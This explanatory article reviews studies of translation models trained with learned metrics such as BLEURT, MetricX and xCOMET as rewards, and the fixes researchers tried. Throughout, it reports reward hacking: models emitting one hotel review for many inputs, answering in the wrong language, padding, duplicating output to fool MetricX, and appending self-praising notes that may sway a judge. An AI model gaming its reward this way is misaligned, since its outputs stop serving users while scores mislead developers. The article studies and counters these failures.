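The German and Chinese models had stopped translating, but judged by BLEURT alone they looked like the two great successes. The English-to-German model answered 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same hotel review, which begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens". The review says in awkward German that the hotel was well located and its staff were obliging, and it includes a nonexistent word, "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). Another 386 sentences got a version that differed only in one capital letter, so more than a third of the test set received this review regardless of what the source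 sentence was about.

Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference. They compared the hotel review with three references that have nothing to do with it:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "123" | 0.8693 |
| "a" | 0.8970 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.8341 |

A real translation often scores lower. In a separate study of German-to-English translation, discussed below, one professional human translation averaged a BLEURT score of 0.716 against another. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the language is different and the version of BLEURT may be too.

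### Which metrics resisted

BARTScore failed even more widely than BLEURT. It scores an output by the probability a language model assigns to it, given the reference or the source. When Yan and colleagues trained translation models on BARTScore, scores on the other metrics collapsed in five of the six translation directions and fell slightly in the sixth, Finnish to English. The German-to-English model's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. With a variant of BARTScore, they also found universal suffixes, which are strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

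The other metrics did not show this problem. Training on BLEU or BERTScore changed little. Training on either COMET or UniTE, a similar learned metric, raised both scores and produced no universal translation.

This resistance is less well established than the failures. BLEU was barely tested, since Yan and colleagues had already used it to choose their starting models. BERTScore peaked within 300 steps in every translation direction, while BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps in English to German. COMET and UniTE are based on the same language model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common base tend to move together, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the translations were good. When one form of UniTE was the target in English to German, BLEU fell by 39%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the translations may have been good but worded differently, but no human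 judges looked at them. They also concede that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

### Why a hotel review?

One of the two causes Yan and colleagues propose is a bias in the training data. The English-German corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". A translation model trained on these sentences produces them easily, and once BLEURT gives one a high score, further training makes it more frequent. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's own training data, which also comes from WMT, has the same bias.

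This explains well why the model produced a hotel review rather than a weather report, but less well why BLEURT scored it highly. According to Sellam and colleagues, the WMT metrics task ratings, at least for the years they used, are for news translations, so it is unclear where BLEURT would have learned to give high scores to text about hotels. BLEURT also failed in English-to-Chinese translation, where the translation model had trained on a different corpus.

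The second cause is how a metric works. BARTScore gives higher scores to more probable text, and the next word in a long repetition of "Mallorca!" is very easy to predict. BLEURT's design, described earlier, may also explain its failure, though Yan and colleagues do not test this. BLEU and BERTScore match parts of the output with parts of the reference, while BLEURT can give a high score without any match. But this can't fully explain the failure, because COMET and UniTE also predict ratings with a neural network and did not fail.

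The difference between the directions is also unexplained. BLEURT-20 had ratings for German and Chinese but far more for English, which may have left fewer weak points for a model to find in English.

### Adding a constraint on single words

To stop the collapse, Yan and colleagues added a second objective, the negative log-likelihood ordinarily used to train translation models. For each word of the reference, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that outputs a hotel review for every input gives most reference words a very low probability, so its penalty is large.

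The combined objective has a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

Loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (negative log-likelihood)

In English to German, the results were best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. At those values, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose while BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT alone, without this constraint, the three learned metrics rose more before the model collapsed, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

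They also combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET as the training target. To check for repeated sentences, they calculated the entropy of the output, which is higher when the output is more varied. If all 3,003 test translations are different, the entropy is 11.55 bits. The human references and the output from each combination reached that value. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as a model choosing evenly among 96 sentences.

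Both measures kept the translation model from producing text that BLEURT overrates, but they did not change BLEURT itself. It would still give the hotel review a score of 0.87 against the reference "123". A constraint used in training one model does not protect anyone else who uses BLEURT to select outputs or rank systems.

### Damaging good text on purpose

A simpler way to test a metric is to damage a good text and see whether its score drops. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for about a dozen metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. For translation, they took 1,000 German sentences with two human translations each and scored one translation against the other, which served as the reference. Then they damaged the first translation and scored it again. A metric fails if the damaged version does not score lower, and the score should keep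 falling as the damage increases.

The damage ranged from mild changes, such as removing articles, to changes that left nothing of the original. The table shows some of the more striking results for translations, summaries and free text. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Damage | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the German source as its own English translation | COMET-QE, a version of COMET without references | 0.114 | 0.126 |
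| Replace a summary with a sentence saying that the summary is coherent and relevant | UniEval, which has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about a summary | 0.864 | 0.905 |
| Add 30 copies of the last four words or word fragments | BARTScore | −2.168 | −1.652 |
| The same | BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.689 |
| Replace ten words or word fragments at the start of a text with random ones | MAUVE, which compares a set of texts with a set of human ones, here using the language model GPT-2 | 0.961 | 0.949 |
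| Replace a text with random sequences of common four-word phrases | Predictability according to GPT-2 | −25.64 | −4.46 |

The faults often follow from a metric's design. MAUVE used GPT-2's representation of the last position in the text, and GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby words, so errors at the start barely affected the score. The same ten random words lowered the score by 99.4% when they were at the end. When MAUVE used another language model, RoBERTa, it penalised errors in any position. COMET-QE did not check the language of the output, but the ordinary version of COMET, which uses a reference, dropped from 0.531 to −0.079 for the copied German.

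Several metrics, including versions of BERTScore, BARTScore and COMET-QE, also failed to penalise cutting off the end of a summary or longer passage. For BERTScore on summaries, He and colleagues found that the remaining text matched the references more closely on average, which made up for the missing content. On single translated sentences, every metric penalised the cut.

COMET-QE also failed to penalize changes of meaning. One test replaced words one at a time with a language model's guesses. This changed "Greens and SPD blamed the State government for shared responsibility" to "Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure" and raised the COMET-QE score by 18.6%.

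BLEURT does well in these tests, and He et al. do not list it under any blind spot. Its one odd result is in the repetition test. Ten extra copies of the last four words lowered the score from 0.716 to 0.666, but 20 copies lowered it only to 0.683 and 30 only to 0.689, even though the text with 30 copies is surely worse than the one with ten.

This good record can be reconciled with the hotel review. He and colleagues tested only English text, and Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT stable when English was the target language. The two studies also looked for faults in different ways. In a damage test, researchers start from a good text and add faults they have thought of. They would have been very unlikely to think of an awkward German hotel review with a made-up word in it, but training produced one by repeatedly adjusting the model to raise its BLEURT score.

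BLEU passed all of the translation tests but agrees with human ratings less closely than most of the metrics that failed some, so passing every test doesn't make a metric good, either.

### When training on BLEURT did no harm

Shu, Yoo and Ha's *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* is the main evidence on the other side. It tests whether a model trained on BLEURT translates better or merely learns meaningless sequences that score well. Training on BLEURT mostly lowered BLEU, but human judges found the translations more complete. All four language pairs had English as the target.

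The preferences were less clear-cut than that summary may suggest. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw translations from two models without knowing which was which. They judged mainly by comparing them with the reference, since few could read the source language. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The combined results for German, Russian and Japanese were:

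| Quality | BLEURT-trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (relevance of the meaning) | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Coverage (nothing left out) | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |

With 50 comparisons per language, the six-point advantage in coverage is about nine sentences out of 150, which could easily be chance. On Japanese, where BLEU had fallen most, the BLEURT-trained model was slightly ahead on coverage (22% to 20%) but behind on adequacy (26% to 29%). These results are better evidence that training on BLEURT didn't ruin the translations than that it improved them, which is still important given how far BLEU fell and what happened in English to German two years later.

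Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations in which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 to be better than the original model's version, ten about equal and five worse. In most of the better ones, the model had chosen words closer in meaning to the reference. For example, where the reference had "recent scientific achievements", it wrote "the latest scientific breakthroughs" instead of "modern scientific breakthroughs". They knew which model had produced each translation, but by their judgments BLEU was wrong more often than BLEURT in this sample.

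They noticed one risk, which concerned rare words, especially names. In an example they constructed, the reference says that Billy Donovan will be the sixth coach of the basketball player Zach LaVine. Two outputs both had "fifth" instead of "sixth" and differed only in the player's surname, yet their BLEURT scores were far apart. The one that called the player "Zach Curry" scored 0.164. This is almost exactly the average score of the original German-to-English model, 0.167, for a sentence with the wrong number and the wrong person. (These scores come from the older, English-only BLEURT and are not on BLEURT-20's scale.)

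This kind of error is harmless when scores are averaged over thousands of sentences, but during training a model may learn to prefer surnames that happen to score well. Shu and colleagues did not report this happening.

Their results and those of Yan and colleagues agree more than the papers' titles suggest. In both studies, training on BLEURT left translations into English intact, and in Yan and colleagues' study the COMET and UniTE scores also rose. The severe failures occurred in translations from English into another language. Requests for Japanese fall into this group, and BLEURT-20 was trained without Japanese ratings, so its scores for English answers to such requests are worth checking.

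### The metrics that replaced BLEURT

Translation researchers now rely mostly on learned metrics other than BLEURT. COMET was the first to replace it. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes COMET as consistently among the metrics that agree best with human judgement, but warns about biases from its training data when people use it in unusual settings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that WMT's first ranking in 2025 combined CometKiwi and xCOMET, two relatives of COMET, with Google's MetricX and ratings by large language models, but did not include BLEURT. Google has since switched to MetricX-25, which predicts ratings for single passages significantly better than MetricX-24, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025).

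xCOMET's scores had almost no correlation with GPT-4.1's ratings on translations from English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. For that language, the organisers therefore also used a metric that counts matching characters and words.

xCOMET's training data fills one gap in BLEURT's by including fluent text about the wrong subject. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) explains that xCOMET's artificial examples include translations with phrases or whole sentences replaced by unrelated ones. MetricX was also trained on artificial errors, modelled on lists of typical translation mistakes. Like BLEURT, it takes in the output and the reference together, whereas COMET processes them separately and combines the results at the end. It is an open question whether that difference helped COMET resist in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, and MetricX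 would be a good test of it.

*REBEAL* (2026) repeated the damage tests on newer metrics. It contaminated human translations in seven ways and counted how often the contaminated version scored higher than the clean one. This happened in 8% of cases on average with xCOMET-XXL and 7% with MetricX-24-XXL, the largest versions of the two metrics. Both did clearly better than BERTScore, at 15%, but their rates rose to 27% and 23% on the most difficult kind of contamination.

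The idea of a universal translation also appears in grammar correction. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes an attack on SOME, a metric that computes a weighted sum of scores for grammar (0.55), fluency (0.43) and preserved meaning (0.02). The attack searches 1,157,370 corrected sentences for the one with the best grammar and fluency, then submits it as the correction of every input. Even if that sentence gets a meaning score of zero every time, it loses at most 0.02 points out of 1. This weakness is visible in the weights, and finding it required no training.

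Nobody seems to have repeated Yan and colleagues' full experiment with xCOMET and MetricX, which would mean training translation models on each metric in several language directions and checking whether they still translate. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) argues that validating a metric should routinely include testing its resistance to manipulation as well as its agreement with human ratings. The closest to such a test for MetricX is Jinnai's work on Japanese-English translation, where MetricX-24 did little to penalise stray formatting and added explanations. These faults are much milder than replacing every third translation with a hotel review, but Jinnai trained on BLEU at the same time, which would have made a complete collapse less likely.

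## Translations in the wrong language that still score well

Ichihara and colleagues also trained on two metrics at once, using BLEURT-20 to preserve meaning and a readability score to reward simple language. They wanted translations that keep the meaning and are easy to read for children and non-native speakers, who may need them in an emergency. Unlike BLEU, the readability score doesn't compare the output with a reference.

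The researchers used GRPO to train three models of about three billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese: Meta's Llama-3.2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Sarashina2.2, which is specialised for Japanese. They also trained Llama and Qwen to translate into Chinese. For each passage, the model wrote eight versions, and the reward for each was its BLEURT score plus its readability score. They measured readability with jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese, reversing the sign of TRank so that easier texts scored higher. They trained the models on the WMT test sets from 2021 to 2023 and ran the final test on the 2024 set.

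### English answers to a request for Japanese

The score of 0.99 came from a passage about how technology has changed our lives over the past decade, "with many working from home". After training, Llama produced "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". The table compares this with a Japanese translation the same model produced after training with a modified GRPO, which the next section describes.

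| Output | jReadability | BLEURT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reply | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| Japanese translation | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.09 |

The English reply simplifies the text fairly well. It turns "decade" into "ten years" and leaves out the detail about working from home. The Japanese version also has a fault: it says people work from "homework". BLEURT correctly scored the Japanese higher, but only by 0.12, while jReadability scored the English higher by 0.59, so the English total is higher by 0.47.

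The next table gives results on the whole test set before and after training. For the win rate, the language model GPT-4o-mini compared outputs from the trained and untrained models, given the English text and the reference. It was instructed to consider both accuracy and ease of reading. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. Lower TRank scores mean easier text.

| Model and target language | Readability | BLEURT | Win rate |
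|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.65 | 53.0% |
| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.66 to 0.62 | 66.0% |
| Llama, Chinese | −2.44 to −2.98 (TRank) | 0.69 to 0.62 | 33.2% |
| Qwen, Chinese | −2.73 to −3.20 (TRank) | 0.73 to 0.71 | 53.9% |

In all five cases readability improved and BLEURT fell, but not by enough to make the failure clear. In the German hotel review, by contrast, training raised BLEURT itself. Llama's BLEURT loss of 0.05 in Japanese is about the size of an ordinary difference between genres. Before training, the same model averaged 0.674 on news and 0.617 on literary texts. A developer who saw BLEURT fall from 0.65 to 0.60 would have had little reason to suspect that the model was answering in English.

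For Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues measured the problem directly with langdetect, a program that identifies languages. The share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after it. The first figure matters as much as the second. If those 14.7% fell at random, about 72% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one that was not in Chinese, so GRPO had plenty of them to reinforce from the start. (The share would be lower if they clustered on certain passages.)

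The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have chosen some answers that a Chinese reader could not use. After training, only 31.3% of Llama's outputs counted as Chinese, yet the model won 33.2% of its comparisons, slightly more than it could have won with its Chinese outputs alone. Ties or mistakes by the language detector are other possible explanations for the gap.

### Japanese with English mixed in

According to Ichihara and colleagues, Llama switched to English gradually, first avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually no longer using Japanese characters. Qwen and Sarashina mixed more foreign text into their Japanese but did not switch completely.

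One of Qwen's test passages is about a painting by Vicente Siso, "People Swimming in the Swimming Pool", that will go on show at a gallery. Qwen left the title in English and wrote the rest in Japanese, but made "Siso artwork" part of somebody's name. This translation scored a perfect 1.0 for readability and 0.68 on BLEURT. A version from the modified training translated the title and scored 0.86 for readability and 0.77 on BLEURT. The example is less clear-cut than Llama's English reply, because leaving a title untranslated can be reasonable and the second version kept the artist's name in Latin letters.

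In a stranger example, Sarashina was asked to translate a headline about Siso's pictures of land and water into Japanese, and it wrote one Japanese sentence followed by a long note in English. The note suggests that "Siso" may be a misspelling or a pseudonym for an artist like Claude Monet, and describes the translation as "suitable for elementary school children and easy to understand". With the note, the output scored 0.77 for readability and 0.61 on BLEURT. A plain Japanese translation scored 0.57 for readability and 0.77 on BLEURT.

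Mixing some English into a Japanese text raises its jReadability score because the formula deducts points for the percentages of certain kinds of Japanese words, and every English word lowers those percentages. The beginner's passage about music and ramen scores 6.08, after deductions of 5.17 for its Japanese words. If half of its words were English, the sentences stayed the same length and the program counted none of the English words as penalised types, those deductions would halve and the score would rise to about 8.66. Each additional English word raises the score a little, so training can move a model toward English gradually, without the model first producing a complete English answer by chance.

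### Models that did not fit the pattern

Despite such outputs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Sarashina to the untrained one in 66.0% of comparisons. Some of the gain in readability was probably real, since a model can also raise jReadability by writing shorter sentences with simpler words. The notes may also have influenced the judge, which was instructed to value text that a child could read easily. Sarashina's note makes exactly that claim about its output. UniEval, described in the previous section, gave a higher score to a summary containing only praise for itself.

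Ichihara and colleagues also trained two larger models for Japanese. Qwen2.5-7B's readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with no trade-off in BLEURT, which stayed at 0.68. Llama-3-8B's readability rose from 0.89 to 0.92, but its BLEURT fell from 0.59 to 0.57, which they interpreted as a slight tendency to over-optimise readability.

Before any training on these metrics, Llama-3-8B scored 0.89 for readability and 0.59 on BLEURT, surprisingly close to the 0.90 and 0.60 that the smaller Llama reached after GRPO had shifted its output to English. The most likely explanation is that the untrained Llama-3-8B often answered in English anyway. This is an inference from the scores, and only a count of the languages in its outputs could confirm it. If it is right, someone choosing an untrained model by its readability score would have picked the one that most often answered in the wrong language.

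### Why a learned metric tolerates the wrong language

The weakness was known before these experiments. In 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* took one online system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored each against a reference in one of the other languages. The table shows the average scores from the version of COMET that uses a reference.

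| Text submitted | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian translation | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Nothing | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

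COMET scores depended more on meaning than on language. A Chinese translation submitted as Russian scored higher than a fluent but unrelated Russian sentence, and a Ukrainian translation lost only 0.056. That ranking is defensible if the score is meant to measure meaning, but a Russian reader can't use the Chinese text.

*REBEAL* tested newer metrics in 2026 by putting the reference, instead of the output, in an unrelated language. This should make the score worse, but xCOMET-XXL failed to penalise the change in 12% of cases and MetricX-24-XXL in 14%. chrF, which counts matching characters, penalised it every time. When MetricX did penalise it, the score changed by only 0.78 points on average, compared with 7.11 for another kind of contamination.

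*REBEAL* suggests that this happens because these metrics are built on multilingual language models, which represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever the language. BLEURT-20 is also built on a multilingual model, which would explain why an English sentence can score 0.57 against a Japanese reference. BLEU would have given Llama's English reply a score close to zero.

### MetricX and xCOMET without a reference

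A reference translation at least indicates the target language. Quality estimation uses no reference, so it has no basis for scoring a Korean translation of an English sentence lower than a Chinese one when the task was to translate into Chinese. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* therefore left the reference-free version of COMET out of its test.

*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a metric that uses a single network to predict how many error points professional translators would give a translation. The network takes the translation together with the source, the reference or both. Scores range from 0 to 25, and lower is better. Translators generally give one point for each minor error and five for each major one, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*.

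Real ratings include too few terrible translations, so the developers added artificial ones, including empty outputs, random words, fluent sentences about something else, and translations with the end cut off. Before they added this material and a broader set of ratings, the metric ranked an empty output below a real translation only 51.43% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Afterwards it did so 97.29% of the time.

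The artificial failures were all in the target language, including the unrelated sentences and the random words, which were drawn from that language's vocabulary. A network trained on these examples learns to give low scores to translations with the wrong meaning, but it isn't directly trained to do the same for translations in the wrong language.

xCOMET has a similar gap. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, trained it to mark the errors in a translation, as minor, major or critical, and to give an overall score. It is good at spotting invented content. On a German-to-English test, the largest version gave more than 90% of translations that had nothing to do with the source a score below 10 out of 100. Its developers also tested it on wrong numbers, names and negations, but not on correct translations into the wrong language.

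MetricX-25 receives the names of the source and target languages along with the text, mainly to help it recognise when leaving text untranslated is appropriate and to judge translations between dialects. The labels also provide the information MetricX-24 lacked to detect a Korean answer to a request for Chinese. Whether MetricX-25 uses them for that probably depends on how many such mismatches its training data contained.

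### Korean for Chinese, and other holes

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained on quality estimation in *Mending the Holes* because it requires only source texts, and they wanted to improve translation for languages such as Swahili, which have few good reference translations. They call the errors that these metrics miss "holes". The table shows four answers to a request to translate an English sentence about the safety of gymnasts into Chinese. The paper puts a minus sign on MetricX scores so that higher is better, but the table shows them as error points, so lower is better.

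| Output | xCOMET (0 to 100, higher is better) | MetricX error points (0 to 25, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | 3.08 |
| Korean translation | 97.90 | 2.36 |
| Chinese translation, given twice | 89.97 | 2.91 |
| Chinese translation with an added claim | 81.06 | 2.05 |

xCOMET gave its two highest scores to the outputs with no Chinese in them. MetricX put the padded Chinese version first, but it charged the Korean answer only 2.36 points, about as much as two minor errors. The padded version adds that athletes can concentrate on training and competing without worrying about safety, which the source does not say.

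MetricX also gave low error scores to other outputs in the wrong language. For a request for Spanish, a Portuguese answer got 1.85 error points, fewer than the 3.11 for a padded answer in Spanish. For a French-to-German request, an Italian translation got 0.35 and a reworded copy of the French got 0.37. An English paraphrase submitted as a Chinese translation got 0.66.

The repeated translation exploits the input format of MetricX, which can take a source, an output and a reference as one piece of text. When a model writes its translation twice, the input resembles that format, and Liu and colleagues believe the metric treats the second copy as a reference that the first matches perfectly. Juraska and colleagues had tested plain duplication, and their metric ranked the duplicated version below the original 99.43% of the time. In the gymnastics example, a line reading "Chinese translation:"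 separates the two copies, which may have been enough to keep the metric from penalizing the repetition. In preliminary experiments, a model with half a billion parameters learned to repeat itself in every output, but the larger models did not.

### Training on quality estimation alone

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a model would find the flaws in the metric. To measure that, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model built to translate among more than 100 languages, with MetricX-24 as the only reward.

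Training raised the share of the model's outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. For translations out of the seven main test languages, the average spBLEU score, a form of BLEU that counts pieces of words, fell from 15.73 to 1.47. The average length fell from 83 word pieces to 40, while the human references averaged 62.

MetricX alone was enough to push the model towards another language, whereas in the experiments by Ichihara and colleagues a second reward pulled it that way. A likely reason is that the model wrote some languages badly and others well. MetricX deducts points for the errors in a clumsy Swahili translation, but it can detect fewer errors in a copy of the source or a fluent answer in a language the model writes better. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they report that models trained this way often simply repeated the source.

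*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a related failure with COMET and CometKiwi. When these scores were the only training reward, the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source, so BLEU fell quickly while the reward stayed high. The remedy was to add BLEU to the reward, which Liu and colleagues could not do because BLEU needs reference translations.

### The language check and word alignment

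They added two components to the reward instead. The first is a language check. GlotLID, a program that recognises over 1,600 languages, identifies the language of each output, and any output in the wrong one gets −25, the worst score that MetricX can give. The second component compares the words of the source and the translation:

Reward = −25, if the language is wrong

Reward = −(MetricX error points) + (20 × word-alignment score), if the language is right

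For the word-alignment score, a multilingual network turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program pairs a source word with a word in the translation if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. The score combines them:

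Word-alignment score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take the ten-word sentence "Boil tap water for one minute before you drink it". If its translation also has ten words and nine pairs match, precision and recall are both 0.9, the score is 0.9 and the bonus is 18 points. If the model adds ten more words that match nothing, precision drops to 0.45, the score to 0.6 and the bonus to 12. The padding removes six points, more than a major error does. Omissions lower recall in the same way.

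The language check ensures that an answer in the wrong language can never score higher than one in the right language, however well MetricX rates it, because the worst possible output in the right language gets −25 error points and no bonus. With BLEURT and jReadability, by contrast, a high enough readability score could make up for any loss in BLEURT.

The bonus for word alignment encouraged translations with source words mixed in, much like the outputs of Qwen and Sarashina, because a word copied from the source matches itself very well. GlotLID alone did not reliably catch these mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added MaskLID, a program that finds passages in a second language, and removed those passages before checking the language and counting aligned word pairs.

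The table shows what each component contributed for LLaMAX. The last two columns cover translations out of the main test languages, and every output in the wrong language gets an xCOMET score of zero.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in word pieces | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
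| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check fixed the wrong-language outputs, but the model still padded its translations. The untrained model's outputs were even longer, so the average length doesn't show that training caused the padding. The spBLEU score is better evidence of harm because it fell below its starting value. xCOMET didn't reflect this drop at all and was highest for the version without word alignment. A team that relied on xCOMET would have removed word alignment, even though it improved spBLEU.

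The metrics also disagreed when Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the word-alignment score. Raising it from 0 to 20 lifted average spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, but worsened the MetricX score and slightly lowered xCOMET. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. They chose 20 based on spBLEU, partly because they expected training to inflate the learned metrics.

### Results across 1,414 language directions

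Liu and colleagues call the full method WALAR. They used it to train three models on about 254,000 sentences and tested them on 1,414 translation directions to and from English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. The averages for the two learned metrics cover only the languages those metrics support, and outputs in the wrong language get the worst possible score.

| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX error points |
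|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 to 19.49 | 64.97 to 71.34 | 7.42 to 5.40 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 to 16.97 | 63.16 to 66.14 | 8.32 to 6.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 to 14.25 | 54.06 to 57.90 | 11.79 to 10.42 |

The MetricX column is the weakest evidence, since MetricX was part of the reward. The spBLEU gains are smaller but stronger evidence, because the reward did not compare translations with references. The method also worked for target languages left out of training.

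Even the best of these models did worse on spBLEU and MetricX than NLLB-200, an older translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters. NLLB-200 averaged 24.32 on spBLEU and 4.84 error points on MetricX. On xCOMET the two were nearly level, with NLLB-200 at 71.24.

Some of the improvement came from answering in the right language. For translations into Swahili, the share of LLaMAX's outputs in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%. However, these figures come from GlotLID, whose check the model had just been trained to pass. A model could learn to write text that GlotLID misclassifies as Swahili, but that is unlikely to be the main explanation, because spBLEU for Swahili also rose, from 13.21 to 17.15.

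Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, rated LLaMAX's translations from 0 to 100 after being shown the human references. The average rating rose from 57.25 to 67.03. On the scale Gemini was given, 66 meant a good translation with only minor issues. Outputs in the wrong language again received the minimum score.

Native speakers also compared translations from the trained and untrained LLaMAX in two directions, shown in varying order so that position didn't reveal the model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and called 34% a tie, leaving 24% for the untrained model. From English to Kannada, the trained model won 51%, tied 39% and lost 10%. Both comparisons confirm the improvement, but only English to Kannada is among the 1,414 directions, so the evidence for the other 1,413 comes from automatic metrics and Gemini.

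## Adding scores together, and the repairs that have been tried

Training on the sum of two scores can still reward a text that games one of them, even if the text loses points on the other. Ichihara and colleagues used the plain sum of readability and BLEURT. Llama's English reply scored lower than the Japanese translation on BLEURT (0.57 against 0.69) but much higher on readability (0.99 against 0.40), so its total was higher, at 1.56 against 1.09.

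Adding a second score protects against gaming the first only if gaming lowers the second score by more than it raises the first, and a plain sum doesn't ensure this. In a sum, one point of readability makes up for one point of BLEURT, so the relative weight of the two scores depends on the scales their developers happened to choose. If jReadability ran from 0 to 0.1, the translation would have the higher total, 0.73 to 0.67.

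### Why the score with the larger spread dominates

GRPO converts each output's total reward into an advantage, which sets how much more or less likely training makes that output:

Advantage = (total reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's total rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. Only differences within the group affect the advantages, so if all eight outputs for a passage had a BLEURT score of 0.9, BLEURT would contribute nothing.

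Ichihara and colleagues prove a theorem about how closely each score is tied to the advantage. Let r be the standard deviation of readability, b that of BLEURT and s that of their sum. Let c be the covariance of the two scores, which is negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The total contains readability itself and BLEURT, so the covariance of readability with the total is r² + c. Subtracting the group average does not change this, and dividing by s gives (r² + c)/s. To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides by both standard deviations. That of the advantage is 1, so only r remains:

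Correlation of readability with the advantage = (r² + c) / (s × r)

Correlation of BLEURT with the advantage = (b² + c) / (s × b)

If the two scores are unrelated, c is zero and their correlations with the advantage are r/s and b/s. On the 206 literary passages of the test set, the standard deviation of Llama's scores was 0.204 for jReadability and 0.065 for BLEURT. That makes s equal to √(0.204² + 0.065²), or 0.214, and the correlations 0.95 for readability and 0.30 for BLEURT. The imbalance is greater for Chinese, because the standard deviations on the same passages were 1.031 for TRank and 0.076 for BLEURT, which gives correlations of 0.997 and 0.07.

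These figures only illustrate the theorem, because they measure how scores differ between passages, whereas GRPO compares eight outputs for one passage. The theorem also assumes a very large group. But jReadability also consistently had the larger standard deviation during Sarashina's training on Japanese.

A weak correlation of 0.30 with the advantage would still push BLEURT slowly upward, but it fell in all five experiments. A negative correlation between the two scores can explain the fall. If that correlation is −0.3, the same literary spreads give BLEURT a correlation of only 0.02 with the advantage. Below about −0.32, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage turns negative, and GRPO then trains the model towards outputs with lower BLEURT scores. Ichihara and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two scores during one of their training runs, though it was far from −1.

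The difference in spread between the two scores does not fully explain the damage. On literary texts, the standard deviation of Qwen's TRank scores was about 12.5 times that of its BLEURT scores, nearly the same ratio as Llama's, but Qwen lost much less BLEURT in training and still won 53.9% of its comparisons. The dominant readability score did the most damage to Llama, which already often answered in the wrong language.

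### Standardising each score first

The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO, standardises each score within the group before adding:

Advantage = (readability − its average) / (its standard deviation) + (BLEURT − its average) / (its standard deviation)

Each score now has the same spread. If two scores are unrelated, each correlates at 0.71 with the advantage, and still at 0.59 if the scores correlate at −0.3 with each other. The scales no longer matter, so a developer can enter BLEURT as 0.69 or 69 without changing the result.

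The table shows the results before and after MO-GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini again judging the win rates.

| Model and target language | Readability | BLEURT | Win rate with GRPO | Win rate with MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
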